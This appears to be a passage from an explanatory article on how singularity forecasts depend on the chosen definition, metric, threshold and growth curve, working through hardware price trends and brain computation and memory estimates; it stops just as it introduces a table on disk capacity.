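# Forecasting the technological singularity: how the choice of trend and metric sets the date

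## What a singularity forecast is made of

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for people to follow or predict. In most accounts, machines more intelligent than people cause it. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He traced the word to a conversation between John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled that it touched on "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a larger public with a 2005 bestseller. Vinge and Kurzweil both gave dates for the singularity, as have many others, and in 2026 several technology executives announced that it had already begun.

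A forecast that dates the singularity by projecting a trend has four parts: an event, a metric, a threshold and a curve. The event is whatever the forecaster means by "singularity". Because it has never happened, there is no data on it to project, so the forecaster projects a metric instead. A metric is a quantity with a measured past, such as the number of calculations a computer can do per second. The threshold is the value of the metric at which the forecaster says the event happens. The curve is the rule the forecaster uses to extend the metric from its present value to the threshold.

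Vinge's forecast has all four parts, though he left the threshold vague. His event was the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. His metric was computer hardware, which had followed an "amazingly steady curve" for decades, and he based his date largely on that trend. His minimum threshold was hardware as powerful as a human brain, but he thought the software would probably be tricky, so the event would have to wait for hardware "substantially more powerful" than the brain. He didn't say how many doublings that meant, so someone who accepts his curve can still disagree with his date by decades.

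### Nine meanings and several dates

Forecasters who give different years for the singularity are often predicting different things. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. The last column of the table, inferred from his definitions, shows what a date would have to refer to under each one.

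| Meaning | What happens | What a forecaster has to date |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Some level on the growth curve, which the forecaster must pick |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | The start of the feedback, or the point where it dominates |
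| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | The first system that can do so |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces something smarter than people | The first such system |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future unpredictable from present knowledge | The point past which forecasts fail |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | The changeover |
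| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | The crisis |
| Inflection point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve | The year in which growth stops accelerating |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite in a finite time | The year in which the formula becomes infinite |

Sandberg thinks few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. He sees three main groups among the other meanings of "singularity": accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Many writers, including Vinge, mix several meanings in one text.

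The meaning of "singularity" affects how a forecaster calculates its date. Under the inflection-point meaning, the singularity is the moment when acceleration ends, so its date can lie in the past. Sandberg cites a study of the history of physics by D. J. LePoire whose best-fitting S-curve has its midpoint in 1925. Superintelligence requires no acceleration. If human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises linearly, machines will eventually overtake humans, and people may see a sudden jump only because they are bad at noticing differences between machines far below their own level. Sandberg also warns that historical growth data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. A forecaster can still project a metric to date one of these events, but needs a reason from outside the trend to link the metric to the event.

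The dates in the best-known forecasts mean different things. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's date was a deadline, the end of the twentieth century, by which he thought it more probable than not that someone would have built an ultraintelligent machine.

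Vinge adopted Good's idea of runaway intelligence growth and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human mind.

Kurzweil's date for the singularity is 2045, but descriptions of the event vary. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), as quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, defines it as a period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In an interview about the book, Kurzweil said that technical progress would be too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow, and that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of the interview. According to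 the publisher's summary of his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, people will connect their brains directly to AI by 2045 and enhance their intelligence a millionfold, and "This is the Singularity." Kurzweil also reaffirmed the date on the radio programme Science Friday in 2024. The billion and the million measure different things, so they don't contradict each other, but anyone checking the forecast in 2045 would need to know which one counts.

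The research group AI Impacts sees no clear reason why the singularity should wait for Kurzweil's figure of a billion, since the developments he expects in the early 2030s would already be profoundly disruptive. It suggests that the figure makes more sense as an upper bound. This seems right, because a threshold far above the point where the disruption should start can safely set a latest date but is a poor way to pick the year.

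The announcements of 2026 use the term in still more ways. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, collects several of them. Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st". Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both said that it was under way, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put humanity only in its "foothills". Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, observes that they hold different positions despite sharing a vocabulary. Stripe's evidence was that, from January, incorporations through its Atlas service more than doubled and new sign-ups rose 50% on the year before. To date the singularity from these figures, a forecaster would have to say what level of business formation would count, and why.

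*Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) defines the singularity as AI raising the pace of science and technology until people struggle to keep up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an International Monetary Fund audience that 2026 had brought convincing evidence of its start. He quoted Vinge in support, but Vinge called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" and expected only "a glut of technical riches" without it. The singularity can therefore begin in 2026 by Clark's definition without the superhumanity that Vinge's requires. Clark also argued mostly from cases, such as AI contributions to open problems in mathematics and to drug design. These cases are striking, but they don't measure the pace of science as a whole, which his definition concerns.

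In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* (July 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went through the definitions in circulation, including loss of human control, a merger of people with machines, an unforeseeable future and Good's ultraintelligence. He judged that none had been met and complained that the executives never said which they meant. His verdict on each definition is open to dispute, but his procedure is the right one, because a claim about a date can't be true or false until someone has defined the event.

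### The crossing date

Suppose the forecaster has settled on an event, a metric and a threshold, and the metric doubles at a steady pace. Write M for its present value, L for the threshold and D for the doubling time in years. After t years the metric has gone through t/D doublings, so its value is

M × 2^(t/D).

The forecaster wants the t at which this equals L. Dividing both sides by M gives 2^(t/D) = L/M. Taking the logarithm to base 2, which counts how many doublings lead from 1 to a given number, and multiplying by D gives

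t = D × log₂(L/M).

The number of years to the event equals the doubling time, D, multiplied by log₂(threshold / present value). When a source reports growth as a yearly percentage, D is ln 2 divided by ln(1 + growth rate). A quantity that grows 41% a year doubles about every two years, and one that doubles every four months grows by a factor of eight each year.

If a metric stands at 50 in January 2027 and doubles every two years, it will reach a threshold of 10,000 in the spring of 2042. The threshold is 200 times the starting value, so reaching it takes log₂ 200 = 7.64 doublings, or 15.3 years. If the metric doubles every four months instead, the same 7.64 doublings take two and a half years, and it reaches the threshold in the middle of 2029.

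Raising the threshold tenfold, to 100,000, adds 3.32 doubling times to the forecast, whatever the metric's current value. That is 6.6 years at a two-year doubling, which moves the date to late 2048, but only 1.1 years at a four-month doubling. An uncertain threshold therefore shifts the date most in forecasts that rest on slow trends. Vinge reports that some participants in a 1992 workshop put the largest computers within three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of the human brain, while others put the gap at as many as ten. The difference of seven orders of magnitude is 23 doublings, which take 46 years at a two-year doubling and under eight at a four-month one.

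An error in the present value affects the forecast date in the same way as an error in the threshold, because the formula uses only the ratio of the two. If the metric is really 25, not 50, the forecaster must add one doubling time.

An error in the doubling time scales the whole wait. If the doubling time is two and a half years instead of two, the wait grows from 15.3 years to 19.1. The further off the threshold is, the more years such an error adds or removes, whereas a tenfold error in the threshold shifts the date by 3.32 doublings at any distance. In this example, a doubling time 43% too short shifts the date as much as a threshold ten times too low. With 30 doublings to go, a doubling time only 11% too short would have the same effect.

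Kurzweil's threshold is machine intelligence a billion times greater than all human intelligence, and a factor of a billion is about 30 doublings. If machine intelligence doubles every year, a forecaster who thinks that matching all human intelligence would be disruptive enough gets a date about 30 years earlier from the same trend.

### Three curves

The formula assumes exponential growth, which means growth by the same percentage every year. Singularity forecasts also use two other curves.

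Logistic growth looks exponential at first, slows as it nears a ceiling K, and levels off there. Sandberg writes it as dX/dt = r(K − X)X, where dX/dt is the amount X gains per unit of time and r sets the pace. X grows fastest at the inflection point, where it is half of K.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. The simplest case is X(t) = C/(T − t), where C is a constant and T is a fixed date. As t approaches T, the denominator shrinks toward zero and X grows without limit.

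In the table, all three curves start at 1 and reach 2 in year 10. The exponential is 2^(t/10), the logistic, which has a ceiling of 10, is 10/(1 + 9 × (4/9)^(t/10)), and the hyperbola is 20/(20 − t).

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.43 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 15 | 2.83 | 2.73 | 4.00 |
| 19 | 3.73 | 3.42 | 20.00 |
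| 20 | 4.00 | 3.60 | infinite |
| 30 | 8.00 | 5.59 | −2.00 |
| 40 | 16.00 | 7.40 | −1.00 |

Over the first ten years the curves stay within about a tenth of each other, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. But the dates they give are far apart. The hyperbola reaches a threshold of 8 after 17.5 years, the exponential after 30 and the logistic after 44. The logistic never reaches a threshold of 12.

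The choice of curve also changes how much the threshold matters. On a hyperbola, the first doubling takes ten years, the next five, the next two and a half, and all the doublings fit into 20 years. Raising the threshold from 8 to 80 delays the crossing by only 2.25 years, from year 17.5 to year 19.75. On the exponential, the same change delays the crossing by 33 years. The threshold therefore hardly matters to a forecaster who assumes a hyperbola, which is part of the curve's appeal and also a reason to be careful with it.

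The formula reaches infinity in year 20 and gives negative numbers from year 21. Computing power and world output can't be negative, so the formula must have stopped describing the quantity at some earlier point, and the infinity is not a forecast. Sandberg compares this with theories of gravity, whose equations also contain infinities. Physicists take those infinities to mark where the theory stops applying, and still use it elsewhere. He quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who fitted such curves to population and financial data and wrote that singularities are "always mathematical idealisations of natural phenomena" and "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". For example, several authors found that world population had closely followed a hyperbola, but it has not done so since 1970.

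Infinite values are impossible, but researchers disagree about whether to reject every model that predicts them. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, whom Sandberg cites, study knowledge X that grows as dX/dt = gX^φ, where g is a constant. Knowledge grows exponentially if the exponent φ is 1, but becomes infinite at a finite date if φ is greater than 1. Hakenes and Irmen consider infinite knowledge in finite time impossible, so they rule out exponents above 1. Sandberg replies that a growth model doesn't need to hold for all time. It can fit the past and the next few decades well, then fail as factors it leaves out become more important.

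His reply is the better one, and two growth rules in his survey show why. Let X start at 1. Under the rule dX/dt = (1 + ln X)X, it grows enormously fast but stays finite at every date. Under dX/dt = (1 + (ln X)²)X, it becomes infinite at t = 1.57. Yet at t = 1 the first curve is higher, at 5.6 against 4.7. Whether a model reaches infinity can thus depend on a detail of the formula that would be hard to detect in the data so far, and the level reached beforehand is little help in predicting it.

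The idea of a technological singularity does not require any quantity to become infinite. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2016) argues that machines might push speed and intelligence to the limits of what is physically possible, far beyond human capacity, in a relatively short time. He grants that this might not be a singularity in the strict mathematical sense but thinks the name fits well enough. A forecaster with a hyperbolic trend should therefore choose a finite threshold, as with any other curve, and treat T, the date when the trend would reach infinity, as the latest date by which it must break.

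The forecaster first defines the event, then chooses a metric and a threshold. The usual metrics are processing speed and its price, storage and data, algorithmic efficiency (how much less computation the same performance needs each year), what software can do, and, most broadly, population, world output and lists of historical milestones. Next, the forecaster chooses the shape of the curve and allows for AI that speeds up its own development, which can make growth faster than exponential. The forecaster then swaps one metric for another to see how far the date moves, estimates the error from the record of older projections, and decides how much to rely on the date.

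## Projecting processing speed and its price

The oldest way to date the singularity uses computer hardware as the metric. The forecaster estimates how many operations per second a computer would need to do the work of a human brain, then projects when a fixed sum of money will buy that many. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s, and Kurzweil used a version of it to set his dates.

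### From the retina to the whole brain

Nobody can count the brain's operations directly. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, therefore looked for a piece of the nervous system whose job a computer could already do. He chose the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movement much as robot vision programs do. It reports on about a million patches of the image, about ten times a second. A vision program takes about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes

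100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate of the retina's processing speed by that ratio to get 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec checked his figure for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so at chess Deep Blue matched an ordinary computer running about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure. The two figures agree if Kasparov applied his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which Moravec thought plausible. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and one third or one three-hundredth would have been about as plausible.

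The step from retina to brain is shaky too. Moravec estimated that the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion. If he had scaled by neuron count, he would have multiplied by only 1,000 and got a threshold of 10^12. He scaled by volume instead because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. That is a fair reason, but the choice raises the threshold by a factor of 100, or 6.6 doublings.

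His own forecasts changed over the years, as Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A project on the scale of the Apollo programme, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer | In about 20 years |
| *Mind Children* (1988) | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
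| *Robot* (1998) | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Between the two books Moravec raised the threshold tenfold and cut the price of the machine tenfold. Together these changes add 6.6 doublings, or ten years at the 18-month doubling time he gave for the 1980s. The date hardly moved because new data had also persuaded him that computing was getting cheaper faster than before. This correction happened to cancel out the other two changes, so the two books are not independent support for 2030.

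Moravec's price trend came from a chart of 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. The computing power a dollar bought had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. In 1990, $1,000 bought a million instructions per second, 26.6 doublings short of the threshold. From there, $1,000 would buy enough computing power in 2016 if it doubled every 12 months, in 2030 if it doubled every 18 months and in 2043 if it doubled every two years. Moravec wrote that the hardware would be in home computers before 2030.

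He chose $1,000 because, although supercomputers would reach 10^14 within a decade, nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when people are so much cheaper. The choice of budget matters as much as the choice of brain estimate. An employer might well pay $30,000 for a machine that did a person's job, and a budget 30 times as large makes the crossing 4.9 doublings earlier.

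### Kurzweil's two thresholds

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil compared several estimates of the brain's capacity and settled on 10^16 calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2020.

Kurzweil used a far higher threshold for the singularity. Ten billion human brains at 10^16 calculations per second each total 10^26, and he expected $1,000 to buy that capacity by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent about a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would add a billion times the capacity of all human brains every year, which is the source of the billionfold figure in his account of 2045.

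Going from 10^16 in 2020 to 10^26 in 2045 takes 33 doublings in 25 years, or one every nine months. Even Moravec's late-1990s rate was slower. Kurzweil thought the pace would keep increasing because a more valuable computer industry attracts more research money. He also expected integrated circuits to reach their limits by about 2020 and a new technology, perhaps nanotube circuits, to replace them as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes. In 2026 the trend still depends on integrated circuits.

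### Several kinds of processing speed

Moravec and Kurzweil plotted how much computing power a given sum of money buys, but "processing speed" can mean several other things. Moore's law, the most famous hardware trend, describes the number of components on a chip rather than speed. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that this number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years.

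Most of the recent measurements are of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations in parallel and now run most AI. The usual unit is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a machine does per second. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fits exponential trends to 102 GPUs released from the mid-2000s to 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) does the same for the largest clusters, groups of chips that work together at one site. The research institute Epoch AI tracks performance per dollar, and its *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) covers energy efficiency.

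| Metric | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | About 2 years | Moore's law |
| Clock speed | Almost no growth since the mid-2000s | Desktop processors |
| FLOP/s per chip (16-bit) | 1.4 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues, mid-2000s to 2025 |
| FLOP/s per dollar | 1.7 years | Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 |
| FLOP/s per watt | 2 years | Epoch AI, leading AI chips |
| FLOP/s of the leading clusters (16-bit) | 9 months | Pilz and colleagues, 2019 to 2025 |

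In ten years, a metric that doubles every two years grows 32-fold and one that doubles every nine months grows about 10,000-fold.

Estimates differ even within a single row. Pilz and colleagues cite a general trend for AI chips of 38% a year at 16 bits, or a doubling in more than two years. Del Sozzo and colleagues get 62% a year, partly because their trend includes the special circuits for AI arithmetic that NVIDIA added in 2017, which other researchers treat separately. Their best chips double in FLOP/s per watt every 1.6 years, but the leading clusters, including cooling and networking, take about 2.4 years.

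Clock speed is the number of steps a processor takes per second. In the 1990s it looked like the natural measure of progress. Desktop processors reached nearly 4 gigahertz (billion steps a second) in 2004, and twenty years later the fastest ran at about 6. The obstacle was heat. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink a transistor to 0.7 of its former length and width, which halves its area. Until the mid-2000s they could also lower C and V to 0.7 of their old values and raise f by a factor of 1/0.7. Power per transistor then fell to 0.7 × 0.7² / 0.7 = 0.49, so it halved along with the area, and the chip ran faster without getting hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

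It ended when manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors made for very low voltages leak current even when they are off. If the voltage stays the same, so does the power per transistor, and since the area still halves, the heat per square millimetre doubles. Manufacturers stopped raising the clock speed and spent the extra transistors on more processors working side by side. This suits GPUs, so FLOP/s per chip kept growing, but Del Sozzo and colleagues observe that better GPUs have generally been more expensive and used more power, unlike the processors of the late twentieth century.

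A forecaster who extrapolated clock speed in 2000 would have been badly wrong within a decade, even though computing as a whole kept improving. Operations per dollar was a better metric because it counts operations regardless of how engineers get them.

The leading clusters have the fastest trend because their owners keep spending more. Pilz and colleagues attribute the 2.5-fold yearly growth in speed to 1.6-fold growth in the number of chips and 1.6-fold growth in the speed per chip. Each year, hardware costs also rose 1.9-fold and power needs doubled. Dividing 2.5 by 1.9 gives about 1.3-fold yearly growth in speed per dollar, a doubling every two and a half years.

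On these trends, the leading cluster of June 2030 will perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16 bits, with two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main constraint. So far, growth has run ahead of the 2.5-fold pace. The leader in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, mostly NVIDIA H100s, and in November 2026 Epoch AI (2026) put the largest known AI data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. But five more years of 1.9-fold annual cost growth after 2030 would raise the hardware cost of a single cluster to about $5 trillion, so a forecaster can use this trend for a few years but not to reach 2045.

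Speed figures can also mislead because they depend on precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. AI programs can work with rough numbers, so chipmakers have gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed. NVIDIA's B300, released in 2025, does 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits and 1.4 × 10^16 at 4 bits. By the halving rule, it would do about 2.3 × 10^15 at 16 bits.

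Comparing an old chip at 16 bits with a new one at 4 bits adds at least two doublings of speed that come from coarser arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize "Huang's law" on these grounds. The law, named after NVIDIA's chief executive, gives nearly twice the GPU growth that they estimate. Chipmakers can't halve the length of a 4-bit number many more times. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) avoids the problem by using 32-bit speed for every chip, but this leaves out the formats that modern AI uses most.

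### When $1,000 buys a brain

The most careful estimate of the threshold comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. One adds up the computation needed to model the brain's neurons and their connections well enough to reproduce what the brain does. Another scales up from a part that machines can already imitate, as Moravec did with the retina. A third calculates the most computation the brain's energy supply could support under the laws of physics.

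He trusts the scaling method less, because the retina may not resemble the rest of the brain and because some recent models of retinal neurons need far more computation than Moravec assumed. Based on the modelling method, he considers 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for the task, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that the task needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

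In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead estimated the processing speed needed to simulate a particular person's brain. They put it at about 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons and about 10^22 if the simulation must include the electrical behaviour of each neuron's parts. Kurzweil likewise allowed up to 10^19 for copying an individual mind, a thousand times his figure for general human ability. A forecaster predicting when a machine will first be as capable as a person has no reason to use these higher numbers.

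For the present value, Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second (a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits per operation). Dividing by 16 gives roughly 8.75 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 16 bits for $1,000. This slightly overstates 16-bit performance, because the newest chips are disproportionately fast at 4 bits.

The table below uses two price trends from Epoch AI. The latest is a doubling every 1.7 years. An earlier analysis found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.95 years for the best GPUs of their day. A threshold of 10^15 is 11.4 times the present value, or 3.5 doublings, which would take six years on the recent trend and a little over ten on the older one.

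| Threshold (FLOP/s) | Whose estimate | Doubling every 1.7 years | Doubling every 2.95 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Low end of Carlsmith's range | Already passed | Already passed |
| 10^14 | Moravec | 2026 | 2026 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, probably enough | 2031 | 2036 |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil, one brain | 2037 | 2046 |
| 10^17 | High end of Carlsmith's range | 2043 | 2055 |
| 10^18 | Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 2048 | 2065 |
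| 10^26 | Kurzweil, all brains | 2094 | 2144 |

Within Carlsmith's range alone, the crossing could already have happened or could come as late as 2055. The recent trend is also uncertain, because it covers only twelve quarters and Epoch AI gives a range of 1.4 to 2.3 years for its doubling time. The processing speed a dollar bought grew by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, so a slightly different window would have given a very different growth rate. The much longer series from Del Sozzo and colleagues shows growth of 41% a year at 16 bits, a doubling time of two years. That rate seems safer to project from, and it puts the crossing of 10^15 in 2033.

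Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well, but he counted the instructions of a general-purpose computer, whereas the table counts 16-bit arithmetic on specialised chips, without the rest of the machine. An ordinary $1,000 computer does far less. Inflation has the opposite effect. $1,000 in 1998 was worth nearly $2,000 in 2025, so adjusting for it brings the crossing forward by about one doubling period.

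Kurzweil's prediction of when $1,000 would buy the processing speed of one human brain has failed. According to Carlsmith, an NVIDIA V100 cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performed about 10^14 FLOP/s, so $1,000 bought about 10^13 FLOP/s, a thousandth of what Kurzweil had expected. If the recent trend continues, $1,000 will buy the processing speed of all human brains half a century later than he predicted. For that to happen by 2045, the speed $1,000 buys would have to double about every six months from the end of 2025.

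A single accelerator looks much closer to the brain if we ignore price. At 16 bits, one B300 performs more than twice Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations per second and about a quarter of Kurzweil's 10^16. At 4 bits, it exceeds both. Even the older H100, which cost about $26,000 in 2025, performs about 10^15 at 16 bits, so the crossing had already happened for a company willing to pay that much for the equivalent of one brain.

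### What happened when the hardware arrived

The oldest of these forecasts can now be checked. Computers had reached one estimate of the brain's processing speed by 2004 and others by 2020, but no machine with general human abilities appeared in either year. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a 1978 essay, Moravec put the gap between computers and the brain at a factor of a million and thought it could be closed in ten years. By 2004, as he later noted, Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and passed 10^13 operations per second, the brain estimate in *Mind Children*. By 2020, a single V100 matched the estimate in *Robot*. That year the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about a billion dollars, did 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, more than the top of Carlsmith's range.

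Moravec answered the first of these failures by arguing that AI progress depends on the computing power researchers can actually use. From 1960 to 1990 general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold, but research budgets shrank and more groups shared them, so the typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second, and AI stagnated. After 1990 the power available to researchers doubled every year, and programs began to recognise speech and steer cars across the country. Chess programs improved steadily throughout, even while the rest of AI stagnated. This fitted his argument, because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines.

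This is decent evidence that more computing power helps, and it explains why little happened in 2004, when supercomputers were used for physics. It doesn't explain 2020, when AI researchers had plenty of V100s (thousands at the leading companies) but still lacked the software.

Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that software might lag behind hardware. According to Carlsmith, Moravec replied to a critic that "computer power is the pacing factor for AI", so he expected the software to follow once researchers had the machines. Kurzweil allowed more time, expecting brain scans to yield a working model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and a computer to pass for a person in conversation by 2029, nine years after $1,000 was supposed to buy a brain's worth of hardware. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) also considers ways of creating the software before arguing for superhuman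 AI within the first third of this century. In each case, the delay between the hardware crossing and the event depends on the forecaster's view of software and can't be derived from the price trend.

Machine learning has made part of the software problem measurable. A learning system gets its abilities from training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition program that uses about 10^10 operations to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. A computer powerful enough to run a brain-like program may therefore be far too weak to train one. This suggests basing forecasts on the total computation needed for training instead of the brain's operations per second. That total also depends on how efficient the training methods are.

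The date when the price trend reaches an estimate of the brain's computation is neither the earliest nor the latest date at which machines could match people. Defenders of the hardware method often treat it as the earliest, because hardware is necessary even if it isn't sufficient. But Carlsmith points out that his methods estimate how much computation would be enough, and that better software might need much less than the brain's way of doing things. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough but 10^13 would also do, machines could match people long before the price trend reaches 10^15. If the software is hard to find, they might not do so until decades afterward.

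FLOP/s is also a poor guide to whether a machine can keep its processors busy. Carlsmith's estimates assume that the machine has enough memory, and can move data to and from it fast enough, to use every operation. Chip memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that rates AI hardware on memory and communication between chips as well as on FLOP/s.

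## Projecting storage, memory and data

A machine that does a person's work has to store what the person knows, so some forecasters project storage capacity instead of processing speed. Their threshold is usually the memory of one human brain or of all human brains together, though some use the information in all the DNA on Earth. Storage is easier to count than speed, because a byte holds the same amount on a disk as on a chip, while the value of an operation depends on its precision. But estimates of human memory vary even more than estimates of the brain's processing speed.

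### How much a brain holds

The lowest well-known estimate of human memory is based on what people learn. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, used several methods, and their results clustered around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes one of them. People read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, and minutes or days later took tests that could detect even a vague memory. Landauer often allowed for good guesses by comparing their scores with those of people who had never seen the material. He then divided the information retained by the study time and got about two bits per second for every kind of material. Over seventy years of waking hours, this comes to about 3 × 10^9 bits. The estimate leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle.

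Higher estimates start from synapses, the junctions between neurons, whose strength changes with learning. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, reconstructed tissue from the rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory. In 17 cases, one nerve fibre made two synapses on the same branch of a neuron, so both had received the same signals. The two synapses in each pair were almost identical in size, which means the brain sets their size precisely. At that precision, the 60-fold range of sizes across the sample allows about 26 distinguishable strengths. A synapse with 26 possible strengths stores log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits.

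Terry Sejnowski, a co-author, said the finding raised the estimate of the brain's capacity to "at least a petabyte" (10^15 bytes), according to Times of San Diego's *Salk finds brains capacity equal to a pentabyte of data* (2016). That seems too high. Merkle gives a range of 10^13 to 10^15 synapses, which at 4.7 bits each would hold 6 to 590 terabytes. A petabyte would take 1.7 × 10^15 synapses.

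Sejnowski also called the result a tenfold increase. According to Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*, the earlier model had three synapse sizes. Going from 3 sizes to 26 is an almost ninefold increase, but it raises the storage per synapse only about threefold, from 1.6 bits to 4.7.

Later measurements have not raised the figure. The same laboratory repeated the analysis with a different method and got 4.1 to 4.6 bits per synapse, according to the Salk Institute's *Upgrading brain storage* (2024). *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives 1.9 to 3.4 bits per synapse, and 1 to 1.5 × 10^12 bits per cubic centimetre of cortex. At that density, a human cortex of about 500 cubic centimetres would hold 60 to 95 terabytes.

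All these figures assume that the brain stores information only in the strength of its synapses. It may also store information in the pattern of connections between neurons. *Cellular computation and cognition* estimates that this pattern could hold 10^11 bits if each cortical neuron can make or drop just ten connections, and 10^20 bits if any neuron could connect to any other, which the review describes as unrealistic.

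Landauer's figure and the synapse figures could both be right, since people may learn far less than their brains could hold. Landauer speculated that this surplus lets people retrieve facts so flexibly. If he was right, a machine may need the surplus too, and the synapse figures are the better threshold. If the surplus only compensates for unreliable cells, 125 megabytes might be enough. Merkle leaned toward the low figure. In 1988 he thought a device with human abilities might need little more hardware than already existed, "if only we knew the correct way to organize that hardware".

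A petabyte is eight million times as large as 125 megabytes, a difference of 23 doublings. If storage doubles every two years, choosing the larger threshold makes the projected date 46 years later.

### When a disk holds a brain

The working memory of personal computers, which they use while running, doubled every 2.3 years between 1977 and 2016. It grew from 64 kilobytes in an Apple II to about 8 gigabytes in an ordinary computer, or 17 doublings in 39 years. KSL's *Human memory capacity comparable to entire Internet, study shows* instead compares the Apple II's 64 kilobytes with the 8-terabyte disks that consumers could buy at the time of the 2015 synapse study. Comparing working memory with disk space in this way gives a 125-million-fold increase, or 27 doublings, one every 17 months.

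Disk capacity has grown much more slowly since then. In 2025 the largest disks on general sale held about 30 terabytes, less than four times as much as in early 2016, so capacity doubled about every five years. The table compares that pace with a two-year doubling from 2016.

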